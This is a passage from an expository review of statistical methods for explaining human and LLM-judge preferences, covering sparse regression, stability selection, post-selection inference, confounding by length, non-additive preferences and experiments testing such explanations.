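The zero also applies only to the shared weights. In the charts of human preferences for individual domains, "Accuracy" is among the ten concepts shown for book and film recommendations, and "Factuality" is among the ten for UltraFeedback. A simple test would be to remove "Expertise" and "Depth of Knowledge" and refit. If "Accuracy" then received a nonzero weight and the predictions were nearly as good as before, we could not tell from the data which of the two explanations is right.

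### When the L1 penalty finds the right features

Even with unlimited data, sparse logistic regression may not recover the right list of features. Suppose people care only about directness and sources, and like both. A third feature, "sounds authoritative", has no effect of its own but tends to occur with the other two. With all three on the same scale, its best approximation is 0.6 times directness plus 0.6 times citing a source.

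A unit of weight on "sounds authoritative" can then roughly replace 0.6 on each of the others, or 1.2 in total. Moving a little weight to it lowers the penalty by 0.2λ per unit and barely worsens the fit, so the model includes it. More pairs would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this reduction in the penalty.

In general, write aⱼ for the weight of relevant feature j in the best approximation to an irrelevant one. The L1 penalty can leave the irrelevant feature out reliably only if

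|Σⱼ aⱼ · sign(wⱼ)| < 1,

where the sum covers all the relevant features. Statisticians call this the irrepresentable condition. With 0.4 in place of each 0.6, the sum would be 0.8 and the condition would hold. It would also hold if people liked directness but disliked sources, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. In logistic regression, the approximation must give more influence to pairs whose outcome the model finds uncertain.

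The true effects must also be large enough that the penalty doesn't shrink their weights to zero, and λ must be large enough to exclude chance patterns. The restricted eigenvalue condition, described earlier, is less demanding but doesn't guarantee that the model selects the right features.

Nobody can check the irrepresentable condition directly, because it depends on which features are truly relevant. A feature list written by a language model probably makes the condition harder to satisfy, because broad concepts such as "Authority" and "Professionalism" overlap with many specific ones, as "sounds authoritative" does in the example.

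### Repeating the selection

A researcher can at least find out whether the list depends on the particular sample. Stability selection repeatedly draws a random half of the pairs, fits the penalised regression and records which concepts get a non-zero weight. It keeps those that appear in a large share of the fits, such as 90%. If each fit selects q of d concepts on average and the required share is s, the expected number of irrelevant concepts kept is at most

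q² / ((2s − 1)d).

If each fit selects 30 of the 624 concepts, and a concept must be selected in at least 90% of fits to be kept, the expected number of irrelevant concepts kept is at most 1.8. This limit holds if the method is equally likely to select any irrelevant concept and does no worse than random guessing. Refitting takes little compute because it reuses Gemini's ratings.

Stability selection can mislead when concepts overlap. If the penalty keeps one of two nearly identical concepts at random, each appears in about half of the fits and neither reaches the 90% threshold, although one of them is always present. Counting how often at least one concept from an overlapping group appears avoids this problem.

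Calderon and colleagues give little evidence for their remark that the leading concepts stay "roughly the same" at different penalties. The chart they cite shows the number of non-zero weights and the accuracy at each penalty, but not which concepts have those weights. Two penalties could each select 20 concepts and have none in common. Listing the top ten concepts at each penalty, or over the 25 random splits they had already made, would test the claim.

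Their charts allow an indirect check of how stable the explanations are, because they cover Gemini-1.5-Pro both with and without step-by-step reasoning, using the same concepts. Nine of the ten leading shared concepts are the same in both cases, compared with five to eight of ten within individual domains. So the shared part of the explanation seems fairly stable when the labels change somewhat, and the domain-specific parts less so. Some of the differences may be real, because reasoning changes some of the judge's choices. Both explanations also use the same ratings, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with new pairs.

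An SAE adds another source of variation because retraining it can change the features themselves. Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds and matched each feature in one to the feature in the other with the most similar description. They also repeated the analysis with a different embedding model. They describe the matches as very similar, which is true of most of the published examples.

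One loose match pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with a feature for brief responses that lack detail. On HH-RLHF, a similar feature for not giving harmful advice raises the win rate by 14 points, while terse answers have almost no effect once length is held constant. Two features with similar descriptions can therefore lead to different conclusions about what people prefer.

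### P-values after selection

An ordinary p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the feature had no real effect. It assumes the researcher chose the feature before looking at the data. The L1 penalty selects features because they are associated with the labels, so testing them on the same pairs uses the same evidence twice.

If none of 624 unrelated concepts has any effect, there is still an even chance that the smallest of their p-values is below 0.0011. A researcher who used the penalty to select that concept, refitted the model and reported p = 0.001 would appear to have strong evidence of a preference that doesn't exist. Using some pairs for selection and the rest for testing, as described earlier, solves this problem. Selective inference can use the same pairs for both steps by comparing the result only with hypothetical datasets in which the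 penalty would have led to the same selection.

Movva and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their SAE learns its features without using the labels. They test every feature whose description passed and divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number tested. On LMArena, 7 of 22 features meet this stricter threshold, and on Community Alignment 29 of 31 do.

In their comparison with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, they did use the labels to pick ten features per dataset before testing those features together. This inflates the count of significant features, though probably not by much, because there were only 32 candidates and the datasets were large.

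Even with a valid p-value, a statistically significant effect can be small. Six of the 31 Community Alignment features change the win rate by three points or less, and at least four of those six are statistically significant.

### Length and other confounders

A feature can predict choices only because it correlates with something else people care about. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time and the number of examples makes no difference. If the response with more examples is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it will win 56% of them (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). A regression on examples alone would show a 12-point difference in win rate (56% versus 44%), all of it due to length. Adding length to the regression would reduce the weight on examples to zero.

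This is why Movva and colleagues control for length. They say that features resembling length emerge as preferences without this control, but the appendix they cite covers other robustness checks. Calderon and colleagues don't include a separate term for length in their model. They match the forum comments on length but don't describe doing so for UltraFeedback or PKU, so a weight on "Comprehensiveness" in those datasets could partly reflect a preference for longer responses.

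Controlling for length can also hide part of an effect. Explaining the reasons for an answer usually makes it longer. A regression with a length term compares an answer that explains its reasons with one of the same length that doesn't, so the weight on explaining leaves out any benefit of the added length.

The length control is also imperfect because it assumes that each additional word changes the log-odds by the same amount. If 100 more words help a short answer but not a long one, the weights on other features can include some of the effect of length. On Reddit, even with the control, a feature for long explanations or personal anecdotes raises the win rate by 29 points, while one for detailed, multi-sentence explanations lowers it by 10. We can't tell from the names alone why such similar features have opposite effects.

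Researchers can control for other suspected confounders in the same way. On LMArena, responses that avoid sexual roleplay have a win rate 14 points lower, which might reflect the dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues added the refusal feature to the regression, and the preference remained. They also removed the 8.8% of pairs in which a language model found an explicit refusal, and the effect didn't change. This makes refusals an unlikely explanation, but researchers can only run such checks for confounders they think of.

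The clearest example of a misleading weight comes from Community Alignment, where emphasising environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues attribute this to prompts for which sustainability was irrelevant. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider the environmental impact of web hosting. In both cases, the annotator preferred a response that just answered the question. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are indifferent to the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning.

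Other features support this explanation. Annotators also favour responses that don't emphasise community ties (+20 points) or technology (+19), and they dislike responses that offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25). Giving direct, practical suggestions without turning to ethical or systemic critiques raises the win rate by 36 points. People seem to dislike digressions on many subjects, and sustainability may be one of them.

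Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation, though. The weight on sustainability varies with the annotators' politics and country, which suggests that values also play a part, unless some groups are just more tolerant of digressions. Adding a measure of relevance to the regression, or estimating the weight only on prompts about the environment, would help separate these explanations. If irrelevance were the cause, the penalty for mentioning sustainability should disappear on the environmental prompts.

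### Weights are not causes

Both studies warn against reading the weights as causes. Calderon and colleagues add that logistic regression can still be a useful approximation under standard assumptions, particularly if it includes the relevant confounders. Movva and colleagues reply that a model can learn a non-causal feature too.

That reply is persuasive when the question is what a reward model might learn from a dataset. A reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to lower the score of any response that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about reducing waste. A developer who wants to prevent this can use the correlation as a warning, even though the annotators had no such preference.

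The weights are a less reliable guide to what the reward model will learn. If irrelevance and sustainability usually occur together, a model could learn to penalise either one and fit the training data about equally well. The weights are even less reliable as advice on writing better responses, because removing sustainability from an irrelevant answer would not make it relevant. To find out whether a concept changes a choice, researchers have to change the concept and observe the result, as they do in some of the tests in the next section.

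### When effects don't add up

In a weighted sum, a concept's effect on the log-odds does not depend on the other concepts, so the model cannot represent a person who values clarity only in accurate answers. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this limit but chose a linear model because people find such models easier to understand.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) examine what goes wrong when the assumption is false. They study people and language models that rate an item on several criteria and also give it an overall score. They assume only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, and call such preferences isotonic.

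They found that the weights can reverse the true order of importance. The following invented example shows how, using 600 answers with scores from 0 to 1.

| Accurate | Clear | Number of answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 300 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 1 |

Accuracy matters slightly more here. It adds 0.1 to an unclear answer and 1 to a clear one, while clarity adds nothing to an inaccurate answer and 0.9 to an accurate one. But a linear regression with a constant gives accuracy a weight of 0.46 and clarity 0.54. The 300 accurate but unclear answers lower the weight on accuracy because their scores are low. The ranking of the weights therefore depends partly on how common each combination is in the data.

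Kitch and Shah also prove that, for some isotonic preferences, every weighted sum ranks at least a fixed fraction of all possible pairs of items wrongly. This holds even if the researcher transforms each criterion or the total, so the σ in logistic regression doesn't help. For example, suppose someone prefers an answer rated 1 for accuracy and 2 for clarity to one rated 2 and 1. A plain weighted sum that matches this preference must give clarity more weight, so it must also rank an answer rated 2 and 3 above one rated 3 and 2, which a real person might not do. These are worst-case results and don't show how often real preferences are this hard to fit.

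Review data suggest that additivity fails in practice. In 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reviewers rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. On Tripadvisor, where travellers rate six aspects of a hotel from one to five stars, an extra star for service mattered most between one and two stars and hardly at all between four and five.

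Kitch and Shah propose an alternative that fits an isotonic function f and a linear function g together. With N overall scores yᵢ and M distinct combinations of criterion scores in the data, it minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/M) Σₓ (f(x) − g(x))².

The second sum covers the M combinations. Here λ pulls f towards a linear function without removing any criteria, and the researchers choose its value by testing on held-out data. With λ = 0, f can be any isotonic function, and with an infinite λ it is linear. On the ICLR 2026 reviews, λ = 0 gave the best predictions and the linear model gave the worst.

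For Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, the method lowered the average squared error from 0.245 to 0.217, or by 12%. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement between travellers who gave the same six ratings, which no function of those ratings can predict. Subtracting an estimate of this noise from both figures leaves errors of 0.041 and 0.013, so the same gain of 0.028 becomes a 69% reduction. A linear model can therefore predict almost as well as this method while describing what people value much less accurately.

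The isotonic method would be hard to apply to the preference models described here. The upper bound on its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the sample size and d is the number of criteria. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as much data with three criteria, 64 times with six, and over four billion times with 32. The fitted function also has no weights to list, so Kitch and Shah plot how the overall score changes with one criterion, or calculate each criterion's share of the predictive power. In the ICLR reviews, the share for the "contribution" criterion is 47%.

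Some preferences about chatbot responses aren't isotonic either. PRISM annotators dislike both responses that assert definitive opinions and responses that decline to give any. On a single scale of how opinionated a response is, they would prefer the middle, which neither a straight line nor an isotonic curve can represent. The SAE avoids this problem because it has a separate feature for each extreme.

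A less drastic remedy is to add products of concepts to the regression. With the score coding, a researcher can multiply a response's accuracy and clarity ratings and subtract the other response's product. The comparative coding doesn't allow this, because it records only which response has more of each concept. Multiplying two comparative values gives the same result when the responses swap places, so the product can't favour either response. Even with the score coding, the 75 shared concepts have 2,775 possible pairwise products, and including many of them would make the list long.

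## Tests of whether the explanations are good

A regression can match a judge's choices and still give weight to the wrong concepts, so researchers have also tested the explanations. They have used them to write responses that suit a judge's apparent preferences and to correct judges and datasets, and they have compared the features with the reasons people give. None of these tests measures whether a shorter list of features explains preferences better. Experiments that vary the number of features have used other tasks, such as pricing apartments and classifying images.

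### Writing responses to suit a judge

If a judge really favours the concepts with the largest weights, responses with more of those concepts should win more often. Calderon and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and the reward model QRM, with 50 new queries from each of their eight domains. Two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, answered each query first without instructions, then with a prompt that defined the judge's top four concepts for that domain and asked them to consider these. As a control, they also answered with a prompt that used four concepts picked at random from the domain.

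The judge compared each guided response with the plain one. The table gives the guided responses' win rate, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Writer | Top four concepts | Four random concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.4 | 44.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 58.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.4 | 45.8 | 11.6 |
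| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1 | 44.1 | 11.0 |
| QRM | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.1 | 36.0 | 14.1 |

The top concepts beat random ones in all six cases, by margins too large to be chance with 400 queries. The random-concept control matters because the instruction itself affects the result. GPT-4o-mini's responses with random concepts beat its plain responses with both LLM judges, while Gemini-1.5-Flash's lost to its plain responses with all three judges.

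Calderon and colleagues say that judges consistently prefer the guided responses to the plain ones, but this is doubtful for QRM. A win rate of 50.1% is an even split, and 55.1% is only about two standard errors above 50%, which does not meet the strict significance threshold they set for six comparisons. The explanation of QRM picks out better concepts than chance does, but responses guided by those concepts do little better than plain ones. GPT-4o changed its choice with the order of the responses in 60% to 75% of comparisons, so its 57.4% win rate comes from 20.1% wins, 5.3% losses and 74.6% ties, with each tie counted as half a win.

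This test measures how the judge's behavior changes when the responses are changed, rather than relying on a correlation in existing data. But it changes four concepts at once, along with anything else the writer alters while following them. A request for "Depth of Knowledge" probably makes a response longer, and Calderon and colleagues don't describe controlling for length in this test.

Random concepts are also a weak control. The top concepts for the LLM judges include "Helpfulness", "Usefulness" and "Expertise", which almost any judge would reward. The random concepts are drawn from a list that includes narrow ones, such as "Recipe Modification", and apparent faults, such as "Ethical Blindness". Another judge's top four concepts would be a stricter control. If GPT-4o preferred responses written to match its own top four over responses written to match QRM's, the explanation would have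 captured something particular to GPT-4o and not just general quality.

Calderon and colleagues used one setting of the L1 penalties throughout, so the test doesn't measure the effect of sparsity. It checks the concepts ranked highest, and a ridge regression that kept all 624 concepts might have had the same four at the top and done equally well.

### Settling a judge's ties

Calderon and colleagues' second use of the explanations is harder to attribute to general quality. When an LLM judge's choice changes with the order of the responses, they prompt a model to pick the response that better fits four listed concepts and to consider nothing else. They then check whether the model's choice matches the human label.

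They tried several ways to choose the four concepts. One takes the concepts with the largest weights in the explanation of the judge, and another takes those with the largest weights in the explanation of human preferences. A third takes the concepts whose human weight most exceeds the judge's, which are the ones the judge undervalues. To keep the test fair, they trained the regressions without the ties they wanted to settle.

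The test used five sets of ties, three from Gemini-1.5-Flash and two from GPT-4o-mini under different prompts, and each of the two models settled every set. An unsettled tie counts as half right, so the starting accuracy is 50%. The table summarises the gains over the ten combinations of set and model.

| How the model settles the tie | Average gain, points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging prompt, no concepts | 3.1 | 0.0 to 6.2 |
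| Four random concepts | 3.2 | 1.7 to 5.2 |
| Top concepts for the judge | 4.1 | 2.1 to 7.3 |
| Top concepts for people | 5.0 | 2.9 to 6.3 |
| Largest human-minus-judge differences | 6.7 | 4.0 to 10.8 |

Random concepts help no more than an ordinary judging prompt, so simply listing concepts is not useful. The differences beat random concepts in all ten combinations, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Calderon and colleagues report a consistent order, from worst to best: random concepts, the judge's concepts, people's concepts, and the differences. The averages follow that order, but four of the ten combinations do not. In one of those four, the judge's top concepts do worse than random ones.

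The gains are also modest. With an average gain of 6.7 points, the model agrees with people on about 57% of these pairs. The largest gain, 10.8 points, comes from the smallest set, which contains 10.7% of all pairs, so it would raise the judge's overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. If the ties came from all 3,200 pairs, that set has about 340 pairs, and the gain has a margin of error of roughly five points. The ten combinations reuse many of the same pairs, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

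Still, this is the best evidence in the study that the weights distinguish one preference mechanism from another. Calderon and colleagues again held the penalties fixed, but they expect other settings to make little difference.

### Correcting a dataset

Movva and colleagues used an explanation to change what a reward model learns. To counter the votes against appropriate refusals on LMArena, they reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was most active, so that the refusal won. They then trained a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B on the relabeled data.

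They measured the effect on the safety section of RewardBench 2. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. The model trained with 1,000 labels reversed got 46.2%. This is a gain of 37 percentage points, or a fivefold increase, though the paper's summary gives it as 37%. Accuracy on the other sections, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The corrected model still failed on more than half of the safety questions.

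Reversing 1,000 labels is a small change to a dataset this large, so the size of the effect means that the feature picks out pairs that matter for safety. It also means that the feature's name describes those pairs well enough for someone to know which way to correct them. An imprecise name matters less here because Movva and colleagues changed only the pairs with the strongest activations.

The experiment does not show that anyone needs an SAE to do this. Once a developer knows that refusals are a problem, a language model can find them directly. Movva and colleagues used one to check for explicit refusals in another analysis. Reversing 1,000 refusals found that way would be a useful comparison. The explanation was mainly useful for suggesting a search for refusals at all. The regression weights only helped draw attention to the feature, and the number of features on the list was irrelevant.

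Movva and colleagues also recalculated the LMArena ratings with the reversed labels. These are Elo ratings, in which a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of 57%. Sixteen of 30 chatbots gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The recalculation measures how much the votes on refusals influence the rankings, but it doesn't test the explanation further, because there is no independent ranking to compare the new one with.

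### Comparing features with people's reasons

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained why they preferred a response. The method of Movva and colleagues never uses these reasons, so they can be used to check its explanations. One annotator chose a bike tour plan because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the most active SAE feature for that pair was for itemised lists.

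For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive for the pair. The high rate for random features suggests that GPT-5 accepted loose matches. If a third of explanations would match any four features by chance, then about 41% match for reasons other than chance, since 41% plus a third of the remaining 59% is roughly 60%.

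Inactive features are also a weak control. Active features describe differences between the two responses, while inactive features describe things on which they are much the same. Anyone explaining a choice between the responses is likely to mention differences, so active features would match more often even if GPT-5 compared them with a neutral description of the two responses that gave no reasons for the choice.

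This test does not depend on the regression, so the match rate would still be 60.4% if Movva and colleagues had multiplied every weight by −1. The test is evidence for the list of features, which seems to cover many of the things annotators notice, but not for the weights. A stricter version would check whether the annotator mentions the feature that contributes most to the predicted choice, and whether that feature's weight has the right sign.

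A low match rate would not have been strong evidence against the model either. Many of the annotators' explanations are brief, and Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's classic psychological work on how poorly people report the causes of their own judgements. For example, an annotator who disliked a response's tone may sincerely write that it lacked detail.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features. The selection started with the ten features that had the largest weights in each of five datasets. Each set of ten was fitted together, and only the features that remained significant were kept. The researchers judged whether each feature would help them understand what people prefer and whether its meaning was clear. By the median rating, 41 were helpful and all 47 were clear.

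The paper calls this a basic "sniff test", which is fair. The researchers didn't compare the features with those from a rival method, or include made-up features to check whether raters were too generous. They rated the written descriptions, so a clear description would pass even if it fit its feature poorly.

The earlier comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI tests the explanations against those of a rival method. When Movva and colleagues put both methods' features into one regression per dataset, the number of significant SAE features fell from 43 to 34, and that of significant principles from 28 to 21. Each method therefore finds some preferences that the other misses. On LMArena, none of the principles captured the preference for Markdown formatting or the votes for unsafe responses, and on Community Alignment they missed the dislike of sustainability advice.

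Counting significant features favours a method whose features overlap little. Two broad principles that both describe a good answer can make each other insignificant, although a reader would learn something true from either one. Movva and colleagues report the same trend with five features per method instead of ten, but they compare the two methods at each length and do not compare short lists with long ones.

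### Two visible features or eight

Calderon and colleagues justify their sparse linear model partly by citing experiments in which people understood such models better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports those experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The results are less favourable to sparse linear models than the citation suggests.

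In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw descriptions of apartments with eight features, such as floor area, the number of bathrooms and the distance to the subway. Some had a model that predicted the price from all eight, and others had one that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

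Each person practiced on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely than others to follow the model on ordinary apartments, even though its estimates were more accurate than people's own. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes less than people who saw only its predictions.

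Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to investigate these results. The results were much the same with prices scaled down to typical American levels. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. They conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, which fits this explanation. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

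These experiments varied the number of features directly, and people could predict a visible model's output more easily when it had fewer features. The experiments do not show that a short list of features helps people use a model well or notice when it is wrong. Noticing errors matters more for preferences, because someone auditing a judge reads the weights mainly to find its faults. This result suggests reading the two responses before the weights.

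The comparison also makes short lists look better than they would for human preferences, where a shortened explanation loses some accuracy. Here, the two-feature model predicted as well as the eight-feature one.

### A test with random explanations

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) found less benefit from short lists. In its experiment, 796 people saw bar charts of feature importance for pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles, and people had to say which would be more accurate. The right answer was always the New York model, because both would be tested on New York listings.

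Each chart showed the importance of 1 to 19 features. The importances came from a lasso, a ridge regression or SHAP, a method that divides an opaque model's prediction among its features. Another group saw random numbers, which the researchers call a placebo explanation.

People with lasso charts were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for ridge and 61.6% for SHAP. People with random charts were right 54.8% of the time, although the expected rate was 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some people ignored the charts and picked the model with the smaller displayed error, so a high score alone does not show that an explanation helped.

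The number of features had no detectable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 on the log-odds scale (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). How strongly this counts against short lists depends on the unit of the estimate. If it is the effect of each additional feature, going from one feature to 19 could lower a 50% success rate to 37% or raise it to 75%, so the result would not show that the number of features has no effect.

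Dinu and colleagues also showed fewer features in the chart without reducing the number the model used. A chart of the top three features from a 19-feature model leaves out the other 16, while the same chart for a model with three non-zero weights includes every feature the model uses. This difference is central to the case for the L1 penalty, and their experiment doesn't test it.

### Sparse and dense versions of one network

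Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, test whether such explanations are good. They took trained networks that classify images or text and refitted only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features found by the earlier layers. They used an elastic net and chose the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For an image classifier with 2,048 features, this left 20 to 30 per class.

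The table compares the original, dense layers with the sparse ones. It also shows each layer's accuracy when limited to the features with the largest weights, which are the ones a summary would list.

| Task | Features in summary | Dense layer | Dense, summary only | Sparse layer | Sparse, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 10 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
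| Types of place (Places-10) | 10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5 | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

Sparsity usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. The drop was almost six points on types of place, but accuracy on insults rose, probably because the dense layer had overfitted.

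The summaries of the dense and sparse layers differ much more. On film reviews, the dense layer's five largest weights alone do little better than guessing, and the layer predicts almost as well without them, so reading only those five would give a wrong idea of how it works. The sparse layer's five largest weights account for all of its accuracy. This is the strongest argument for fitting a sparse model instead of listing the largest weights of a dense one, although the argument doesn't hold for types of place, where a summary of the dense layer loses nothing.

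The same check would be easy to run on preferences. Calderon and colleagues show ten concepts in each of their charts but don't report how well the regression predicts from those ten alone.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the image classifiers' outputs. Online workers saw pictures representing five of the features a model used for a class of object, with each feature's weight but not the name of the class. They had to pick which of three photographs the model would score as most likely to belong to the class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, which is hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

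The gap arose partly because the workers saw a larger share of the sparse model, five features out of 20 or 30 rather than five out of 2,048. The sparse model's features may also have been easier to recognise, since in a separate task workers could identify the visual pattern behind a feature in 20% more cases when it came from the sparse layer. We therefore can't infer from this result how people would do with ten named concepts compared with 30, when every name is equally clear.

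In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used the short list to find a fault in the original network. Developers had retrained a toxicity classifier to stop treating words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of abuse. After Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse last layer, these words made up 43% of the words displayed for features that counted against toxicity, so the classifier was now treating them as signs that a comment was not toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly classified as toxic changed its prediction in 74.4% of cases, compared with 62.2% for the original dense version.

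This is close to the intended use of a white-box preference model, in which the list from a sparse model suggests a fault in an opaque one and an experiment on the opaque model confirms it. The difference between 74.4% and 62.2% shows that the sparse model exaggerated the problem. Wong and colleagues had an advantage over Calderon and colleagues, because the sparse and dense layers in Wong's study use the same internal features. Calderon's regression on Gemini's ratings doesn't use QRM's internal features.

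### What a shorter list gains and loses

Predicting the model on display is the clearest benefit of a short list. For a surrogate it isn't enough, because the reader wants to predict the judge and not the regression. Write a for the share of pairs on which the regression matches the judge, and s for the share on which a reader correctly predicts the regression. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reader predicts the judge correctly when both are right or both are wrong, so

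match = as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

Suppose a reader correctly predicts the full regression's output 80% of the time and a shorter regression's output 90% of the time. These two rates are invented, but the values of *a* come from Calderon and colleagues, with the model that has only shared weights standing in for the shorter regression.

| Mechanism | Model | a | s | Reader's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
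| GPT-4o | Full | 80.0% | 80% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | Shared weights only | 79.5% | 90% | 73.6% |
| Human preferences | Full | 65.5% | 80% | 59.3% |
| Human preferences | Shared weights only | 62.3% | 90% | 59.8% |

For GPT-4o, the shorter list is clearly better, because it loses half a point of accuracy while the reader gains more than five. For human preferences, the loss and the gain are nearly equal. Shortening a list can therefore be worthwhile for one mechanism and not for another, even when the concepts and readers are the same.

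These averages may matter little to someone who wants to know why a particular response lost. In the earlier example with two features, an L1 penalty of 0.042 keeps the feature for directness and drops the one for citing a source. In the one pair in ten where only one response cites a source, the list of kept features leaves out the likely reason for the choice.

When features don't overlap, a pair of responses that differs only in a missing feature has a weighted sum of zero, so the model predicts 50% and the reader can see that something is missing. But real concepts overlap, so if responses with sources also tend to sound expert, and the list includes "Expertise" but not sources, the model will predict the right winner. Expertise will then appear to explain the preference, and the reader won't notice that sources are missing from the list.

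This is most likely to affect rare features. For example, a short list ranked by standardised weight could leave out the PRISM feature for answering only "yes", even though that feature is probably the best explanation available for the few pairs where it differs.

A fair experiment would show people concept lists of different lengths from the same preference regression and ask them to predict the judge's choices on new pairs of responses. Researchers would report results separately for pairs where the shorter lists omit the deciding concept. They could create such pairs by editing one response, for example by removing its source, and keeping the pairs where the edit reverses the judge's choice.
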